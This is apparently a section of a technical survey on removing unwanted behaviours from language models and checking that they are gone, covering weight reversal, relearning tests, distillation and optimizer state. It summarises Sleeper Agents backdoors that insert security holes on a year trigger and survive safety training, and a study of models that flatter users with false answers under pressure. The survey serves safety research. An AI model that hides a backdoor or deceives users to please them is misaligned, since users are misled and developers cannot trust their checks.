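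In the emergent-misalignment runs, a few steps on good data removed most of the misalignment, and a few steps on bad data brought it back. As in Rao and colleagues' experiments, a difference in answer length could explain part of that fast recovery. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on modest amounts of data, and it assumes that training on one example keeps affecting other examples in roughly the same way throughout. Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so their experiments show only that the models behaved as the theory predicts.

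## Removing a behaviour and checking that it is gone

A model can stop showing a behaviour and still relearn it unusually fast, as Huang and colleagues found when they reversed fine-tuning and then repeated it. A low score after an attempted removal is therefore only one of four things to check:

1. **Absence.** On varied prompts, including any known triggers, the behaviour is no more common than in a model that never had it.
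2. **Relearning.** A short, fixed course of retraining brings the behaviour back no faster than it teaches the behaviour to a model that never had it.
3. **Internal traces.** The weights and activations show no more sign of the behaviour than that other model's do.
4. **Other abilities.** The model can still do everything else it should.

Most of these checks need a reference model that never had the behaviour. For a fine-tuned behaviour, this is usually the base model, or a matched control if the fine-tuning also taught something worth keeping. For an ability learned in pretraining, researchers would have to train a new model on filtered data, which few can afford except at a small scale.

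### Undoing the change in the weights

If the base weights have stayed frozen, taking off an adapter leaves exactly the base model. There is then nothing left to test for, although anything useful that the adapter taught has gone too. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, measured this with a recoverability factor,

1 − KL(base, restored)/KL(base, adapted),

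where each KL term measures how far a model's output probabilities are from the base model's. In two small Qwen2.5 models, unloading the adaptation gave a factor of 1 to within numerical precision. Changing the shared weights directly and keeping no copy gave 0.

This contrast follows directly from the setup, since one model got its original weights back and the other did not. An adapter keeps the original weights separate by default, but developers who fine-tune every weight can reverse the change just as exactly if they keep a copy of the original weights.

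The reversal stops being exact once someone trains on top of the adapter. Suppose a first stage adds ΔW₁, and a second stage, run with the first adapter attached, adds ΔW₂. Taking off the first adapter leaves

(W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂) − ΔW₁ = W₀ + ΔW₂,

which is a model that nobody trained or tested. The second stage may have adjusted to the first, much as training compensates for a direction that researchers subtract while it runs. It may also have copied the behaviour into ΔW₂, for instance if its data included answers from the adapted model. And if the second stage continued the same adapter, ΔW₁ no longer exists separately unless someone saved it.

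Subtracting an update from merged weights recovers the original weights almost exactly, but rounding can cause large relative errors in weights that are small compared with their update. A weight of 0.0001 with an update of 0.001 merges to 0.0011, where neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.000008 apart. Rounding to the nearest one can leave the recovered weight wrong by about 0.000004, or 4%. Restoring the weights from the original file is safer if it is available.

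Developers may want to subtract only the harmful part of an update. A matched control suggests a way to estimate that part, ΔW_bad − ΔW_control. But subtracting it from the harmful model gives

W₀ + ΔW_bad − (ΔW_bad − ΔW_control) = W₀ + ΔW_control,

which is just the control model. The difference is only useful on some other model, where nothing guarantees that it still corresponds to the behaviour.

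Ablating a direction is more selective. If u is a unit vector, replacing ΔW with (I − uuᵀ)ΔW in every matrix that writes to the residual stream stops the update from writing along u, because uᵀ(I − uuᵀ)ΔW = 0. This leaves the base model's own use of u intact, but it also leaves the rest of the update, and further training can add the missing component back. Even without further training, the behaviour is hard to eliminate this way. When Drake and Eberstadt erased a medical model's own misalignment direction from its activations, about half of the misalignment remained.

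### Identical outputs, different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show why testing a model's answers is not enough. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the reference model's output probabilities in both languages, until almost no difference remained. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the same outputs.

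Finally, they trained all three on Korean. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference model, while the one started from random weights learned at about the reference model's speed. The same thing happened with small models that were trained to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The models' outputs had been nearly identical before the retraining, so the difference must have come from something the old weights had retained.

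A relearning test compares two learning curves like these. Both models train on the same examples in the same order, and the researcher scores them on held-out questions after fixed numbers of steps. Lee and colleagues repeat this at several learning rates and report the highest score at each point, since a model that resists one kind of retraining may not resist another.

If the behaviour returns during retraining much faster than the reference model can learn it, the weights must still contain something useful for it. A slow return is weaker evidence that the behaviour is gone, because this particular retraining may have been a poor way to bring it back.

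### Corrective training and sleeper agents

Corrective fine-tuning trains the model on good examples until the bad behaviour stops. It doesn't require the old weights or the data that caused the problem. But a behaviour can stop long before the representations behind it fade. A fast recovery can also be partly due to the length of the good answers.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes the best-known failure of corrective training. Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The backdoors could survive supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training could make models better at recognising the exact trigger, so that they behaved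 well on every prompt the developers tried.

Since then, researchers have become better at finding and disabling planted backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor flagged most triggered conversations without being given the trigger, and Masiak and colleagues stopped a backdoor in small models by removing a few per cent of a sparse adapter. Removal by further training has been less successful. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing unlearning methods often failed to undo the effects of poisoned training data, even though they were given the poisoned examples.

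### Unlearning deception under pressure

Tang and Khanna's *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (September 2026) studies a more ordinary conditional behaviour. Tang and Khanna gave two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, a system prompt that made keeping the user happy their main objective. The user then suggested a wrong answer. R1 correctly answered Darwin when asked which Australian town Japan bombed in February 1942, but when the user suggested Sydney under this system prompt, R1 told them they were absolutely correct.

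Each training example pairs a model's own answers to one question with and without the pressure. An example counts only if the model is right without pressure and asserts the falsehood with it. The sets also include some cases in which the model lies while playing a role, such as a company's spokesperson. Tang and Khanna compared several ways of using these pairs, all with LoRA:

- **Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** makes the deceptive answer less probable but does not specify a replacement.
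- **Counterfactual distillation** trains the model to give, under pressure, the reasoning and answer it gave without pressure.
- **PACT**, their own method, uses the same answers but starts the reasoning with a sentence that notes the pressure and decides not to follow it. It also trains on the original model's responses to harmless system prompts.

| Model | Method | Deceptive answers | Secrets kept, of 30 | System-prompt rules followed | Reasoning that mentions the user |
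|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | None | 66.6% | 27 | 94.2% | 99.8% |
| QwQ | NPO | 2.5% | 18 | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| QwQ | Counterfactual distillation | 0.7% | 2 | 74.8% | 34% |
| QwQ | PACT | 1.0% | 28 | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| R1 | None | 50.4% | 28 | 82.4% | 91.1% |
| R1 | NPO | 25.0% | 25 | 82.6% | 76% |
| R1 | Counterfactual distillation | 2.5% | 2 | 54.8% | 14% |
| R1 | PACT | 2.5% | 25 | 81.4% | 97.8% |

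NPO's low rate on QwQ is misleading. Under pressure, the model gave the correct answer only 22.4% of the time, compared with 72.7% without pressure. It often still flattered the user but left out the false statement. With PACT, accuracy was nearly the same with pressure (73.1%) as without it (73.4%).

Counterfactual distillation removed the deception but caused what Tang and Khanna call context blindness. Its training examples contain reasoning from a model that never saw the pressured prompt, so the trained model learned to ignore system prompts in general. When asked to help keep a surprise party secret, it might still list the party among the possibilities. Scores on school mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, because those tests have no system prompt. A check for side effects therefore has to include harmless tasks that use the same kind of input as the trigger.

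The removal of deception partly carried over to new prompts. Tang and Khanna tested this with counterfactual distillation, which trains towards the same answers as PACT. When the instructions were reworded or the pressure was placed in the user's message, the share of flagged answers fell from 23–75% to 3–10%. Lying about facts while playing a role fell only by about half, from 44% to 21% in QwQ and from 35% to 18% in R1. Role-playing cases had made up less than a fifth of the training examples.

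The relearning results were much worse. A string-matching program, which counts slightly more answers as deceptive than the judge behind the earlier table, gave these rates before and after ten steps of retraining:

| Model | Method | After removal | After ten steps on the original examples | After ten steps on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ (71.1% originally) | Counterfactual distillation | 1.1% | 65.2% | 78.8% |
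| QwQ | PACT | 2.9% | 59.3% | 71.8% |
| R1 (63.1% originally) | Counterfactual distillation | 4.9% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| R1 | PACT | 6.8% | 78.6% | 77.7% |

Ordinary training did not have this effect. After 100 training steps on honest answers to related questions, the models with counterfactual distillation were still at 2.2% and 5.8%.

To see how much of the return was new learning, Tang and Khanna gave the original models the same ten steps. Those models then gave in on 44% (QwQ) and 31% (R1) of the questions they had previously answered honestly under pressure. This suggests that the treated models were partly recovering an old behaviour. The comparison is limited because the original models already had the behaviour, and the questions they had answered honestly may be the ones on which they are hardest to sway. No version of either model that never had the behaviour was available.

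Simulating the retraining during counterfactual distillation slowed the deception's return. QwQ's deception rate was only 4.0% after ten steps of retraining on the original examples, but 85.7% after 25 steps, the same as without the simulation. A relearning test that stopped at ten steps would have made the removal look lasting. The context blindness also got worse, with only 7% of QwQ's reasoning mentioning the user.

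Tang and Khanna also found that, after counterfactual distillation, a simple classifier could still tell pressured prompts from neutral ones by their activations, with 93% to 99% accuracy. In an early layer, the direction separating the two kinds of prompt was almost unchanged. Near the end of the network, the activations for pressured prompts had moved to the opposite side along the original direction. In QwQ, their average went from +176 to −171. Tang and Khanna suggest that removal is shallow because it adds this late shift, which a few steps of training can cancel.

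The late shift is informative, but the classifier's accuracy is weak evidence of whether deception remains. The prompts contain different words, so an honest model's activations would also differ, and a model has to detect pressure to resist it. A classifier that predicts which questions lead to deception would be more relevant. Tang and Khanna tried this, but their classifier was barely better than chance even on the original models, so it could not show whether deception remained.

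### Distilling into a fresh model

Since the old weights seem to be the problem, Lee and colleagues replaced them. They first suppressed the unwanted ability with a standard unlearning method, then trained a randomly initialised model to imitate the suppressed one. The new model relearned Korean or multiplication much more slowly than the suppressed model, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data.

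How much distillation helped depended on the quality of the suppressed model. In the arithmetic experiment, one method left the model with 80% accuracy on the wanted skills and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. Another left it with 62% and 6.8%, and distillation helped less in that case.

Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one only partly. Their method, UNDO, starts the new model from

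θ = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN,

where N is random noise and β sets its scale. With α = 0, the weights are those of the suppressed model. As α approaches 1, almost nothing of them remains. Imitating the suppressed model then repairs the abilities worth keeping. Higher values of α made relearning slower but required more repair.

They scored robustness on a scale where 0 is unlearning alone and 1 is training from scratch on filtered data:

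(P_UNDO − P_unlearning)/(P_filtering − P_unlearning).

P is performance on the unwanted task after retraining. For example, if the three models reached 35%, 80% and 20%, the score would be (35 − 80)/(20 − 80) = 0.75. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

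UNDO worked less well on a realistic model, Gemma-2-2B. It slowed relearning of the hazardous biology and hacking knowledge covered by a benchmark, but lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as pretraining.

They also removed broad abilities rather than a conditional habit such as deception. Distillation can remove a behaviour only if the teacher's outputs don't convey it, and outputs can convey more than they appear to. In "subliminal" transfer, for example, a student model picks up its teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers. A distilled model therefore needs the same four checks as any other.

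### When later training changes the result

Checks at the end of training can miss something that has not reached the weights yet. The Adam optimiser does not apply each gradient all at once. It keeps a running average, called the first moment:

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ.

With the common value β = 0.9, and ignoring Adam's other scaling, a gradient has only 10% of its total effect on the weights at the step where it is computed. The other 90% is spread over later steps.

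In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) tested whether a trait could persist in the optimizer's first moment, a running average of past gradients. Xu trained one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on number sequences from an owl-loving teacher and a matched copy on sequences from an ordinary model, then transferred only the first moment from the owl-trained copy to the other. The transfer left the second copy's weights, activations and outputs unchanged. As training continued without the owl-loving teacher's data, differences in weights and activations appeared and grew. Transferring both the weights and the first moment reproduced almost all of the eventual effect on behaviour, but transferring either alone did not.

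Later training also determined whether the owl data made an owl-related answer more or less likely. Xu continued training from the same saved states in three specially constructed ways and measured the log-probability of an owl-related answer relative to an alternative. The average effects of the owl data were −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658. The first nearly halves the relative probability of the owl-related answer, and the last nearly doubles it. Ordinary continuations with randomly ordered data also produced effects in both directions, 29 positive and 13 negative.

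The evidence for these effects comes from models of about a billion parameters or fewer, and the main comparisons continued training for only 8 or 16 steps. The effects matter mainly to developers who resume training from a full checkpoint. Publishing only the weights, or starting the next stage with a new optimiser, discards the first moment but keeps any changes already made to the weights.

Later training can also make a useful behaviour disappear. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained adapters for Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One model saw 579 solutions about eight times each, another saw 4,480 solutions once, and a third saw the same 579 problems about eight times but with a new solution each time. Sheikh then continued each adapter on everyday instructions, either for one epoch or in a shorter stage with a higher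 learning rate. Accuracy, with the model made to reason before answering, was:

| Reasoning data | After reasoning training | After one epoch of instructions | After the harsher stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated solutions | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| Many solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| Repeated problems, new solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

The fragile model does not stand out in the first column. The effect had the same direction in every repetition with mathematics, but the extra loss in the harsher stage ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across different sets of repeated solutions.

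The later updates were nearly at right angles to the original weight change, with cosines between −0.02 and −0.06. Even at −0.06, a later update a third as large as the original would undo only 2% of it. A skill can therefore fail while almost all of the weight change that accompanied it remains. For the same reason, a removal update that looks unrelated to the original may still suppress the behaviour without removing the original weight change.

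Sheikh suggests that large adapter matrices amplify later training. When B and A both change slightly, the change in their product is approximately BΔA + (ΔB)A, so the same step moves the weights further if the matrices are large. Repetition had about doubled the size of B. Merging the fragile adapter into the base weights and starting a new one prevented the loss in the one-epoch stage, where the model scored 96.2%. In the harsher stage, its score still fell to 86.4%, compared with 95.1% for the model that had seen each solution once, so large matrices can't be the whole explanation.

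The recovery tests show how easily researchers can mistake a suppressed ability for a lost one. Prompting the broken model to continue with the word "Wait", or preventing it from stopping before it had finished reasoning, recovered less than half of the lost performance. By a criterion Sheikh had set in advance, this meant the ability was gone. But five steps of reasoning training closed 98% of the gap between the broken model and the one that had seen each solution once. Twenty steps on examples of reasoning with almost no mathematics did just as well, so the model can't have been relearning the mathematics.

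### The dispute over "unlearning"

Yoon, Jun and No argue that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of specified training examples. Unlearning succeeds when it produces the same distribution of models as training on the full dataset without those examples. A weaker version allows the two distributions to differ by a chosen amount. Under this definition, teaching a model to refuse questions about weapons, or to stop discussing a particular author, would need another name, such as suppression or editing. Removing deception, as in Tang and Khanna's experiments, would also need another name, because nobody can identify the training examples that caused the deception.

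Their main reason is that the word implies a guarantee that many tests don't check. Suppose developers must remove the influence of mathematical reasoning examples that they used without permission. A model that refuses those exact problems would pass a test of forgetting, even if it kept the general skill it gained from them. Pushing the score as low as possible can also be a mistake. A model that never saw F may still answer some of the questions using what it learned from other sources, so a score of zero can be further from the goal than a moderate one.

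One objection is that many users only need the model not to reveal something, and another is that nobody can retrain a frontier model for every request. A retrained model may also be a poor standard, since it can make up answers or reproduce the forbidden fact from other training data. Yoon and colleagues reply that these objections justify pursuing other goals, but under other names. They consider qualified terms, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", a reasonable compromise if each has its own standard of evidence.

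The objection that retraining takes too much computation is much weaker for fine-tuning. If F is the whole fine-tuning set, the model trained without it is the base model. If F is a harmful part of a mixed set, the developer can repeat the fine-tuning without that part, which takes far less computation than pretraining. The strict definition is therefore practical for most of the behaviours that researchers plant by fine-tuning.

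But the definition doesn't specify how to measure the distance between models, so comparing outputs alone would satisfy it. By that measure, the bilingual model that Lee and colleagues trained to imitate an English-only one would count as successful unlearning, even though it relearned Korean much faster. Yoon and colleagues also recommend recovery tests, which have to be part of the standard whatever the goal is called.

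### Evidence for removal

Before calling a behaviour removed, researchers should name the reference model and decide how large a difference from it they will accept. Finding no significant difference isn't enough. With only a few hundred answers per checkpoint, two relearning curves could look alike even if one model relearns the behaviour noticeably faster. To detect such a difference, researchers would need more answers, several retraining seeds, and curves that continue until the reference model has clearly learned the behaviour.

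Developers should also vary the strength and content of the retraining. If examples that don't teach the behaviour bring it back in the treated model but not in the reference model, the treated model probably still had it. Tests of the model's internals need the same comparison, since an honest model may also represent a trigger. Developers who expect to train the model further should repeat the checks after a typical next stage, using the optimiser state they would carry over in practice.

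Restoring the original weights makes most of this checking unnecessary. For any other method, without a relearning comparison, a low rate of bad answers shows only that the behaviour is suppressed on the prompts tested.
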